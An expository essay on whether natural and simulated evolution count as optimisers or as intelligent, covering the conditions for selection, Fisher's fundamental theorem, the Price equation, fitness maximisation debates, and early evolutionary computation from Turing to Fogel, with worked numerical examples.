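# Evolution as an optimiser, the question of its intelligence, and its use to set neural network weights

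## What selection is, what network weights are, and what is in dispute

Evolution by natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more or fewer offspring than those that don't. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain how organisms come to suit their surroundings without anyone designing them. Since the 1950s programmers have imitated the process on computers to search for solutions to problems. Since the late 1980s some have used it to set the weights of neural networks, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output, and by 2025 researchers were applying it to language models with billions of weights. People who write about this work often describe evolution as an optimiser, and some describe it as intelligent. Others dispute both descriptions, and part of the disagreement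 comes from people using the same words for different claims.

### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents' contribution to future generations correlates with their offspring's. Lewontin argued that the population will change as long as all three hold.

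Lewontin's wording of the last principle is a little too strict, as the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) showed with a simple case in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose that the tall members of one generation have more offspring than the short ones, that height passes from parent to child, and that height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. The population gets taller even though fitness is not inherited, so only the trait has to be heritable. Parents and offspring only have to resemble each other in that trait more than randomly picked members of the two generations do. The conditions are then variation in some trait, inheritance of that trait, and differences in reproduction associated with it.

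Selection without reproduction is culling. For example, a disease that kills one type faster than another changes their proportions in a population. Godfrey-Smith thinks it largely right to treat culling as only one part of natural selection.

These conditions don't require genes, or even organisms. Lewontin pointed out that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and one of his examples is a test-tube experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster than the original. With an inhibitor of copying present, the ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. At those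 rates, a mixture that began with equal numbers of each would hold about 1,450 resistant molecules for every ordinary one after 41 minutes with the inhibitor, if the ingredients did not run out.

Biologists define reproductive fitness as the expected number of offspring that an organism or type leaves, relative to others in its population. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, as critics of Darwin have long complained. Most philosophers of biology reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fit organism can have bad luck and never reproduce, just as a fragile glass can never break.

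The definition is good enough for most purposes, but it is inexact because it ignores how offspring numbers vary and how long reproduction takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of one organism that has two offspring every year and another that has one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Their offspring counts are equal, yet A grows by a factor of 2 a day and B by a factor of √2, about 1.41. So even biologists find it hard to write down a single quantity that selection favours, and whether selection raises a population's average fitness is a further mathematical question.

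### The same loop in a computer

A computer can meet the same conditions with anything that it can copy with errors. Say a programmer wants a good shape for a wing and describes the shape by a list of numbers. The program makes twenty copies of the list and adds a small random change to each. It scores every copy, perhaps by simulating the wing in flight, discards the low scorers, and makes the next batch of copies from the ones that remain. Then it does the same again, for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Copying supplies the inheritance, the random changes supply the variation, and the scores decide which lists contribute to the next generation. Computer scientists call procedures of this kind evolutionary algorithms, and they call the rule that assigns the scores the fitness function. (A program that drew a thousand random wings and kept the best one would only be culling.)

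The usual summaries of natural selection assume that a whole population breeds in step, generation by generation. Godfrey-Smith notes that this is literally true of annual plants, many insects and some other organisms, but not of most. The program fits these summaries better than most organisms do because it is written to breed its population this way.

The larger change is that a programmer writes the fitness function. Oaks in a forest leave more or fewer seedlings, in surroundings that they and their competitors keep altering, and a biologist has to estimate their fitness because nothing assigns them a score. In the program, each candidate is scored first, and the number of copies it leaves depends on that score. The programmer can therefore decide in advance what counts as better, and can keep that standard fixed for the whole run or change it by editing a line of code. If the standard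 is wrong, the procedure will produce candidates that score well but are useless.

Godfrey-Smith treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance within biology, and a pigeon breeder's birds do evolve by selection. But the distinction matters a good deal to the question of whether evolution optimises anything, because anyone can read the program and see what it optimises.

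### Weights and backpropagation

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Take a very small one, with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two units in the middle (the "hidden" units) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function $s$:

$h_1 = s(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3)$

$h_2 = s(w_4x_1 + w_5x_2 + w_6)$

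The output unit does the same to the hidden units:

$y = s(w_7h_1 + w_8h_2 + w_9)$

That makes nine weights to set, counting the three biases $w_3$, $w_6$ and $w_9$, and nothing else needs setting. Let $s$ give 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, and let the weights, in order, be 1, 1, −0.5, 1, 1, −1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. The network then outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. Changing the eighth weight from −1 to 1 makes it output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Training a network means finding weights that give the wanted outputs. A large language model differs from this small network in having billions of weights and more complex wiring.

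Most programmers find the weights with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. The method needs a smooth curve, such as $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, in place of the abrupt $s$. If the error for one example is $E = (y - t)^2$, where $t$ is the wanted output, calculus gives $\delta = 2(y-t)\,y(1-y)$ at the output, and the rates for all the weights follow from $\delta$ by multiplication. The error changes with $w_9$ at the rate $\delta$, with $w_7$ at the rate $\delta h_1$, and with $w_1$ at the rate $\delta\, w_7\, h_1(1-h_1)\, x_1$. One run forward and one run back give all nine rates. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also work for nine weights, but a billion weights would need far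 too many runs.

All this requires an error that is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the weights change, so that the rates exist. With the abrupt $s$, moving $w_3$ from −0.5 to −0.6 alters none of the network's four outputs, so the computed rate is zero and gives no direction to move in. At the exact point where an output flips, there is no rate at all. The same difficulty arises when a network plays a game and the only feedback is whether it won. The evolutionary loop is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses only the scores of trial points, so it can run on wins and losses as long as some variants score better than others. Its disadvantage is that each trial yields one number, however many weights the network has, while a backward pass yields one number per weight.

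### What it would mean for evolution to optimise

Calling evolution an optimiser or an intelligence can mean that it optimises something, that it produces intelligent things, or that the process itself is intelligent. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

To judge whether evolution optimises, we need a definition of an optimiser that does not assume a mind. Here, an optimiser is a process that tends to move a system towards states that rank higher on some measure, whether or not anything represents that measure. Training by backpropagation qualifies, with low error as the measure, and so does a working evolutionary algorithm, with the fitness function as the measure. Natural selection qualifies if populations under selection tend to rise on some measure, which is a question of fact that doesn't depend on whether nature has intentions.

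One problem is that a stone rolling downhill also qualifies. If we rank its positions by how low they are, it moves to higher-ranked ones until it reaches the bottom, and if we push it part of the way back up, it rolls down again. Worse, we can nearly always find a suitable ranking after the fact. When the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) tried to define the concept in *Optimization*, a reader objected in the comments that any behaviour can pass for optimisation unless there is some limit on the preferences we may attribute to a system.

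The definition can be tightened in several ways, but none includes and excludes exactly what people want. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word for systems that search internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. That excludes the stone, and also a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle only because a human designer did the searching. Read literally, it excludes natural selection too, since nothing in a forest represents reproductive fitness. The paper nonetheless uses evolution as an illustration of an optimiser, conceding in a footnote that this is an "evocative analogy" not expected to survive close scrutiny. An evolutionary algorithm does meet the definition, because its fitness function is written in its code.

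Yudkowsky offered a looser test, under which it is useful to call a process optimising when its behaviour is easier to predict from its goals than from its exact internal state. For example, someone could predict that the chess computer Deep Blue would win without being able to predict its moves. But a stone bouncing down a rough slope also seems to pass this test, since its resting place is easier to predict than its path. Yudkowsky's other restriction, that an optimising process must climb a ranking, is stricter. In biology, one version of a gene can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. A population going through this cycle is not climbing any ranking, so on his account it is not optimising, even though selection acts throughout.

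It may be better to treat optimisation as a matter of degree, and to ask how much disturbance a process can overcome and how easily its destination can be changed. A wall stops the stone, while a person who wanted it at the bottom would lift it over. A programmer can redirect the loop by editing the fitness function, and Spiegelman's inhibitor changed which RNA molecule took over the tube, though a sceptic could reply that adding an inhibitor just reshapes the hill. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail lists finding an exact definition among its core research problems. Meanwhile the loose definition will do, provided we accept that the stone is a very weak optimiser and that "evolution optimises" means little until somebody names the measure and shows how reliably populations rise on it.

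### Intelligent products and intelligent processes

Evolution has clearly produced intelligent things, since humans are among them. Hubinger and colleagues use this case to distinguish a process from its product. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of thumb that selection produced. Humans also plan, and they do so in pursuit of their own goals. Some people decide not to have children, for example, which is a poor choice for reproductive fitness but may be an excellent one for their own goals. So a product can have goals and be good at reaching them even when the process that produced it has different goals or none.

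We therefore cannot infer how intelligent a process is from how intelligent its product is. Intelligent engineers design bottle caps, so an unintelligent product can come from an intelligent process. Concluding that natural selection is intelligent because it produced intelligent people requires the extra premise that only intelligence can produce intelligence, and Darwin's theory is an attempt to explain organisms without appealing to intelligence. Likewise, even if a network with evolved weights plays a game superbly, that does not establish whether the loop that set the weights is intelligent.

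Whether evolution is itself intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined. Yudkowsky measured the power of an optimising process by how small a target it hits, meaning the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one observed. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits of power, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. He defined intelligence as that power relative to the resources spent. By this definition, he judged evolution a real optimiser but "stupid by human standards", since human engineers use vastly less time and material, even though they could not yet build a butterfly. Evolution would rate far higher if resources were ignored, and would not count as intelligent at all if intelligence required foresight.

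Natural and simulated evolution may also fit the same definition of intelligence differently. A definition that requires an explicit objective includes simulated evolution but excludes natural evolution. If the definition takes into account the time and resources used, judging them means comparing an afternoon of computing with billions of years of life on a whole planet. In simulated evolution, programmers also choose the fitness function, how a list of numbers encodes a candidate, and the size of the random changes, so some of the intelligence in a successful run may be theirs.

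## What natural selection increases, from Darwin to Price, 1859–1972

### Darwin's metaphor

Darwin took the word "selection" from animal breeders. A pigeon fancier, for example, breeds from the birds that have a quality he wants, then picks again from their young. Darwin wanted a name that would connect this practice with what happens in the wild, but the word suggests that someone is choosing. Before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, the Harvard botanist Asa Gray objected that Darwin was using "natural selection" as an agent. Darwin answered that he used it much as a geologist uses "denudation", and that without it he would have to keep writing out a very long formula, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, a history of the term.

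Critics kept raising the objection, and Darwin added a paragraph defending the term "natural selection" to the third edition (1861). He granted that it was literally a "misnomer", but pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements without supposing that an acid elects its base, and that nobody complained when an author wrote of gravity ruling the planets. He used "Nature" to mean only the combined action of many natural laws.

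This did not satisfy Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the theory independently. He complained to Darwin in a letter of 2 July 1866 that many intelligent people still could not see that selection works by itself. One recent reviewer thought it needed the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser", and the French writer Paul Janet held that it needed thought and direction. Wallace blamed the comparison with breeders and the habit of personifying nature, a habit he admitted sharing. He proposed using Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. He added that "selection" was slightly wrong even as a metaphor, because nature exterminates the most unfavourable variations more than it picks out special ones.

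In his reply of 5 July, Darwin said he liked Spencer's phrase but noted that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb. He also thought the old term was too widely used to give up, and he still saw some advantage in linking natural with artificial selection. In the fifth edition (1869) he used both terms, adding Spencer's phrase to the heading of the chapter on natural selection and at thirteen places in the text. He also kept the defence of the metaphor but changed "misnomer" to "false term", as the side-by-side editions on Darwin Online show.

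Wallace also criticised Darwin for using "natural selection" to mean both the preservation of favourable variations and the change that this preservation produces. Darwin called the criticism "unanswerable". Whether a population becomes fitter when the fittest survive in every generation is a question of arithmetic.

### The selection recursion

Take types that breed true, so that every offspring belongs to its parent's type. Let $w_i$ be the expected number of offspring of an individual of type $i$, before any comparison with the rest of the population, and let $p_i$ be the type's share of the population. Type $i$ then contributes $p_i w_i$ offspring for every parent in the population, and all the types together contribute the mean fitness, $\bar{w} = \sum_j p_j w_j$. Dividing one by the other gives the type's share in the next generation:

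$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean and shrinks if it is below. Multiplying every fitness by ten would leave the shares unchanged, so selection depends only on relative fitness.

Suppose two types are equally common and have fitness 1.1 and 1.0, so mean fitness is 1.05. The fitter type's new share is $0.5 \times 1.1 / 1.05$, or about 0.524, and the other's is about 0.476. The new mean fitness is about 1.0524, a gain of 0.0024. The variance in fitness is the average squared distance from the mean. Each type is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025, and dividing it by the original mean fitness of 1.05 also gives about 0.0024.

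The match is no accident. If the fitnesses stay fixed, the new mean is $\sum_i p_i' w_i = \sum_i p_i w_i^2 / \bar{w}$, and subtracting the old mean leaves

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i p_i w_i^2 - \bar{w}^2}{\bar{w}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness can't fall. It rises fastest when the population is most varied and stops rising when only one type is left. In the example, the fitter type makes up over 99 per cent of the population after 50 generations, and mean fitness is just under 1.1. Under these conditions, selection optimises mean fitness.

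This holds only if the types breed true, their fitnesses stay fixed, and the population is large enough for chance to average out.

### Fisher's theorem and Wright's landscape

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a similar-looking result for sexual organisms in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. As he stated it, the rate at which a population's fitness increases at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Fisher measured fitness as a rate of growth in continuous time, so his equation does not divide by mean fitness. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics and said it held "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

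Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean what geneticists now call additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that can be predicted by adding up the average effects of single genes. The sickle-cell gene shows how this can differ from the total variation in fitness. People with one copy of the sickle version resist malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose that people with no copies have 80 per cent of the fitness of those with one, and that people with two leave no children. Selection then holds the sickle version at one sixth of all copies of the gene. At that point 25 people in 36 are born with no copies, 10 with one, and 1 with two, so fitness varies a great deal. But the two versions of the gene have the same average fitness, so the additive variance is zero, and so is the rate of increase given by the theorem.

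In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright compared the possible combinations of genes to a landscape in which height represents fitness, the picture most people now associate with selection. Dietrich and Skipper liken its peaks and valleys to those on a topographical map. Selection pushes a population uphill, and the population may end up on a minor peak with a much higher one nearby.

Suppose that organisms of type ab have fitness 1.0, that changing either gene alone (to Ab or aB) lowers fitness to 0.9, and that changing both (to AB) raises it to 1.2. In a population of ab organisms, selection removes the single mutants that would have been the first step towards AB, so the population gets stuck at ab. Wright proposed that a species is split into many small groups. Chance fluctuations might carry one of these groups through the less fit types to AB despite selection, and its descendants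 could then spread. Fisher agreed that such fluctuations happen but thought them much less important to adaptation. *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011) traces much of the acrimony between them to this disagreement.

Wright took Fisher's theorem to mean that selection drives populations up the steepest route to a peak in mean fitness. Fisher vigorously rejected this reading. The philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, points out that Wright's conclusion would not follow even if mean fitness never fell, because a population could still stop short of a peak.

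A population stuck on a minor peak is still an example of optimisation, because it rose as far as it could by small steps. But a population can also fall to lower fitness, which is a greater problem for the idea that selection maximises fitness.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Let organisms meet in random pairs, let the payoff be the number of offspring, and let offspring play as their parents did. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, then

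$$w_C = 3x, \qquad w_D = 5x + (1 - x) = 1 + 4x$$

Defectors always have higher fitness than cooperators, by $1 + x$, so their share always grows. But mean fitness is $1 + 3x - x^2$, which falls as cooperators disappear, from 3 when nearly everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. Selection alone brings the population to the lowest mean fitness possible in the game. The variance formula fails because the fitnesses do not stay fixed. Each new defector lowers the fitness of everyone it meets.

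Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. It isn't rare. Trees that grow tall to shade their neighbours are in a similar position, since a forest of short trees would get the same light while growing less wood.

Sexual reproduction can also lower mean fitness, even when every combination of genes has a fixed fitness. Suppose that the matched combinations AB and ab have fitness 1.1 and the mismatched ones, Ab and aB, have 1.0. Half the population is AB and half is ab, they mate at random, and each offspring takes each gene from either parent with equal chance. A quarter of the offspring are mismatched, so mean fitness drops from 1.1 to 1.075. Selection then raises the matched types' share of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, from 75 to about 77 per cent. But mating breaks up more matched combinations than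 selection added, and mean fitness falls again, to about 1.063.

If the two genes had sat so close together on a chromosome that parents always passed them on together, the mean would have stayed at 1.1. But this kind of linkage can also help a damaging gene spread, if it sits next to a very useful one. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. Birch reports that Moran thought this debunked the idea of an adaptive landscape. A defender of the landscape could reply that mating, not selection, lowers fitness in such models, but that reply doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma.

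A type's share can also change through luck in survival and reproduction, which geneticists call drift. Suppose one individual with a 10 per cent advantage appears in a large population of constant size. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, the individual has a one in three chance of leaving no offspring, and its line eventually dies out about 82 per cent of the time. Most new improvements of this size are therefore lost. The recursion gives the average outcome, and in a small population the actual outcome can be far from it.

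Finally, the surroundings can change. Selection may have made a population of hares white over thousands of snowy winters, but if the snow stops, their white coats make them easy to see.

### Price's reading of the theorem

Fisher claimed that his theorem was completely general, even though he knew that mean fitness can fall and had constructed an example himself. The explanation that many now accept came from George Price, who worked on evolutionary genetics at University College London. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that everyone had mistaken what Fisher meant by the "increase in fitness". Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that he ascribed to natural selection. He counted everything else as a change in the environment, including the effects of genes on one another and of one organism on another.

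The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this split. Suppose 90 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators have fitness 2.7, defectors have 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. After one generation, only about 84 per cent cooperate. If the fitnesses had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6, the mean would have risen by 0.112, which is exactly the variance in fitness divided by the mean. But both types do worse when there are more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.187, so mean fitness falls by about 0.075 overall. In Fisher's terms, selection raised fitness while the environment deteriorated, but here the deterioration came entirely from the increase in defectors that selection caused.

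Price's evidence was partly textual. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher had written of the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio", which fits the partial change and not the total. Price also explained why Fisher cared so little about the total. Fisher's fitness is a growth rate, and no species can keep a growth rate far from zero for long without dying out or overrunning the Earth. Fisher therefore pictured a balance of forces, which Price wrote as

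$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C}$$

Here $M$ is mean fitness, $W$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, $D$ is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and $M/C$ is the drag from crowding, with $C$ a constant. The theorem concerns only $W$.

Price had rescued the theorem but found it disappointing. On his reading, selection always improves a species' fitness to live "under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Because those conditions keep changing, the standard of fitness changes too, and the improvements need not add up to lasting progress. He thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise, and he called for a deeper theorem about fitness measured by some fixed standard.

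Crow (2002), in *Here's to Fisher, Additive Genetic Variance, and the Fundamental Theorem*, maintained that the theorem is not exact as Fisher stated it, and therefore not a theorem, although it captures a great deal in a simple statement. The biologist Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defended the partial change as a robust and simple intuition that Fisher had explained badly. Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that the partial change is the part caused by selection. When selection changes how common genes are, it often changes their average effects too, and the partial change leaves this out. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that where genes interact, selection cannot act in a constant environment of this kind, because it changes the environment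 by acting. The prisoner's dilemma supports Birch, since it would be odd to attribute the gain of 0.112 to selection and the loss of 0.187 to something else.

### Price's equation

Price had already published a more general result. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, offered a mathematical treatment of selection of any kind, genetic or not. Let $z_i$ be the value of some trait in parent $i$, let $w_i$ be the parent's actual number of offspring, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between the average trait value of those offspring and the parent's own. The change in the population's average trait is then

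$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$, measures how the trait and the number of offspring vary together. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no linear association. The expectation, $\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$, averages the difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, and includes every change in the trait between parent and offspring. Dividing by mean fitness turns both terms into changes per offspring.

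If a plant 10 cm tall has one offspring, a plant 20 cm tall has three, and every offspring is 1 cm shorter than its parent, then mean fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and height is 5. Selection contributes the covariance divided by mean fitness, or 2.5 cm, and the shrinking contributes −1 cm. Average height rises by 1.5 cm, from 15 cm among the parents to 16.5 cm among the offspring, which are 9, 19, 19 and 19 cm tall.

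The equation applies even without genes. One of Price's examples was a college course that students are more likely to pass if they have a higher IQ. The covariance between IQ and passing gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start the course and those who pass it. The other term matters only if the course changes their IQs.

The trait in Price's equation can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the selection part of the equation becomes $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar{w}$, which is the gain in the recursion. The other part is the change in fitness between parent and offspring, which was zero for the types with fitness 1.1 and 1.0 and strongly negative in the prisoner's dilemma. Price's equation is so general because it is true by algebra, whatever the population does. For the same reason, it can't by itself establish that any trait will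 keep rising, since the covariance and the transmission change must be supplied again for every generation.

### Whether organisms maximise their fitness

Behavioural ecologists mostly still assume that selection maximises fitness. They ask, for example, how many eggs a bird should lay to leave the most surviving young, and they expect real birds to lay about that many. This assumption is about individuals, and it can hold even where mean fitness falls. When everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator would get 0, so every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

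In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen describes a gulf between biologists who assume something close to optimisation and biologists who think, on theoretical grounds, that no useful sense of fitness is optimised. His Formal Darwinism project tries to bridge it. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, he argues that when biologists say fitness is maximised, they do not mean that a quantity always rises as a system changes, and that examples in which mean fitness falls therefore do not refute them.

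The project began to take mathematical form with Grafen (2002), *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*. Grafen linked a version of Price's equation to an optimisation programme of the kind that economists use to describe a rational chooser. The programme has a set of possible traits or behaviours and a quantity to maximise, here the expected number of offspring relative to the population's mean. He proved that if every individual has the best option in the set, no inherited score is expected to change, and no other option in the set would spread if it appeared. He also proved the converse, and that if individuals differ in the quantity, every gene's expected change in frequency equals the gene's covariance with that quantity.

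Grafen's proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their genes fairly, and that every individual faces the same problem. The 2002 proofs also exclude social behaviour and frequency dependence. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour by replacing an organism's number of offspring with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Frequency dependence is harder to include. Two of his colleagues, Gardner and Welch, suggested treating the mixture of types as part of the environment, but then the best option can change every generation. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that anything closely related to fitness is maximised in such cases.

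Birch mainly objects that Grafen's conditions do not pick out the points at which populations settle. With the sickle-cell numbers above, the population settles where 26 people in 36 lack the fittest combination of genes. A population can also be optimal without staying that way. If everyone had exactly one sickle copy, everyone would be optimal and there would be no fitness differences for selection to act on, yet a quarter of the next generation would have no copies and another quarter would have two. Mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.7. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases and concedes that they may call the meaning of his links into question.

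One way around the problem is to consider evolution over a longer time. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, set by genetic detail, before it reaches a final one. A mutation that gave malaria resistance without anaemia would spread and move the population on from its sickle-cell stop. But the mutation has to appear, and the environment has to stay the same until it does, and theory can't guarantee either. Birch therefore recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and looking instead for principles that hold under particular conditions, with evidence that those conditions held while a given trait evolved. This seems right, and it still lets ecologists use optimality models wherever they can show that the models fit.

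The recursion does support one exact claim without any assumption that fitnesses stay fixed. If we divide it for type $i$ by the same formula for type $j$, mean fitness cancels:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j} \times \frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

If types breed true and drift is ignored, the fitter of two types always increases relative to the other. With sexual reproduction, the claim applies to versions of a gene, provided each copy a parent carries has an equal chance of being passed on. A version then becomes more common when its carriers, weighted by how many copies they carry, leave more offspring than average. The formula allows the fitter type's increase to change $w_i$ and $w_j$, so selection can favour the fitter type in every generation without raising any fixed quantity.

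## The first simulated evolution and its claim to be artificial intelligence, 1948–1975

### Turing's comparison

In nature, the standard of fitness shifts as populations change. A programmer can keep it fixed, and some of the first people to consider doing so hoped to find intelligent machines that way. Alan Turing raised the idea in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. One kind was "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for combinations of genes with survival value as the criterion, and he thought its success gave his suggestion some support. Treating evolution and thinking as kinds of search is a weaker claim than saying that evolution thinks.

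Turing (1950) returned to the idea in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind directly, so he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it. He did not expect to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

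Turing hoped that breeding machines this way would be quicker than evolution, because the survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter could also trace the cause of a weakness and think of a change likely to fix it, without waiting for a random mutation. Both advantages come from the experimenter's intelligence, so an intelligent machine bred this way would be poor evidence that random variation and selection are intelligent.

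Turing also argued that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted other ways to communicate with the pupil as well, such as a language for giving orders, whereas most evolutionary algorithms receive only a score.

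### Friedberg's self-written programs

In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg tried to get a computer to improve its own program from its results, without being given a precise method. He simulated a very simple computer whose programs had 64 instructions, and his procedure kept two candidate instructions for each place in the program. The procedure ran the program, checked whether the answer was right, and credited the instructions in use if it was. Over time it favoured the instruction with the better record in each place, and it occasionally put in a random new one. This only loosely imitated evolution, since instructions competed for places and whole programs left no offspring.

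The machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. The following year, *A Learning Machine*, the second part of the work (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), reported some improvement. Grading the instructions or splitting a problem into parts could help.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was not persuaded. He reckoned the original machine had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have, and the improved one was still slightly worse than chance. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, he called the underlying trouble the "mesa phenomenon". In a hard problem, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. A search by small steps therefore moves mostly over flat ground, where its trials give no useful information.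 Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak was usually harder than escaping a minor one, which had been Wright's worry about populations.

Friedberg's method of assigning credit made this worse because it kept a separate record for each instruction. An instruction's effect depends on the others in the program, so one that is useful in one program may be useless or harmful in another, and its individual record means little.

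### Fogel, Owens and Walsh

Lawrence Fogel, an American engineer, evolved something much simpler than machine code. His research programme, which he started at General Dynamics in 1961, contrasted directly with AI work that modelled human biology and psychology, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*. In 1966, he and his colleagues Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh published the results in the book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*.

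They defined intelligent behaviour as the combined ability to predict what will happen next in the surroundings and to turn that prediction into "a suitable response in light of some objective". An unsigned set of lecture slides that shares the book's title, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, quotes the definition and describes the experiments. The definition does not require language, consciousness or likeness to human thought, so a heating system that starts up before a forecast cold night arguably meets it.

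To test prediction, they reduced the environment to a string of symbols and the predictor to a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only memory. When it reads a symbol, the symbol and the current state together determine what it predicts and which state it enters next.

The first experiments used the cycle 101110011101, repeated endlessly. A run started with identical machines, scored them on the symbols received so far, and kept three. Each of the three had one randomly changed offspring, and the best three of the six survived. After several rounds, the best machine predicted a symbol it hadn't yet received.

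A made-up example with two states is small enough to follow by hand. Each parent starts in state A and follows these rules:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | predicts 1, goes to B | predicts 1, goes to B |
| B | predicts 1, stays in B | predicts 1, goes to A |

The parents predict 1 whatever they read. On the first ten symbols of the cycle, 1011100111, they make nine predictions and get six right. Now suppose that a mutation makes one offspring predict 0 when it reads 0 in state A. Its run goes like this:

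| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | B | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It gets seven right. A second offspring predicts 0 when it reads 1 in state B, and gets only five. In a third, reading 0 in state B leads to state A, but the machine still always predicts 1, so it gets six. The procedure keeps the machine with seven and two of those with six, and discards the rest. After reading the tenth symbol, the best machine predicts 1, but the eleventh symbol is 0. The procedure adds the new symbol to the record, which changes every machine's score, and selection continues.

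Predicting this cycle perfectly requires at least eight states, so a two-state machine cannot do it. If a machine were in the same state and read the same symbol at two different points in the cycle, it would make the same predictions from then on, although the cycle continues differently from those points. The machine must therefore be in a different state each time it reads one of the cycle's eight 1s. Eight states are also sufficient.

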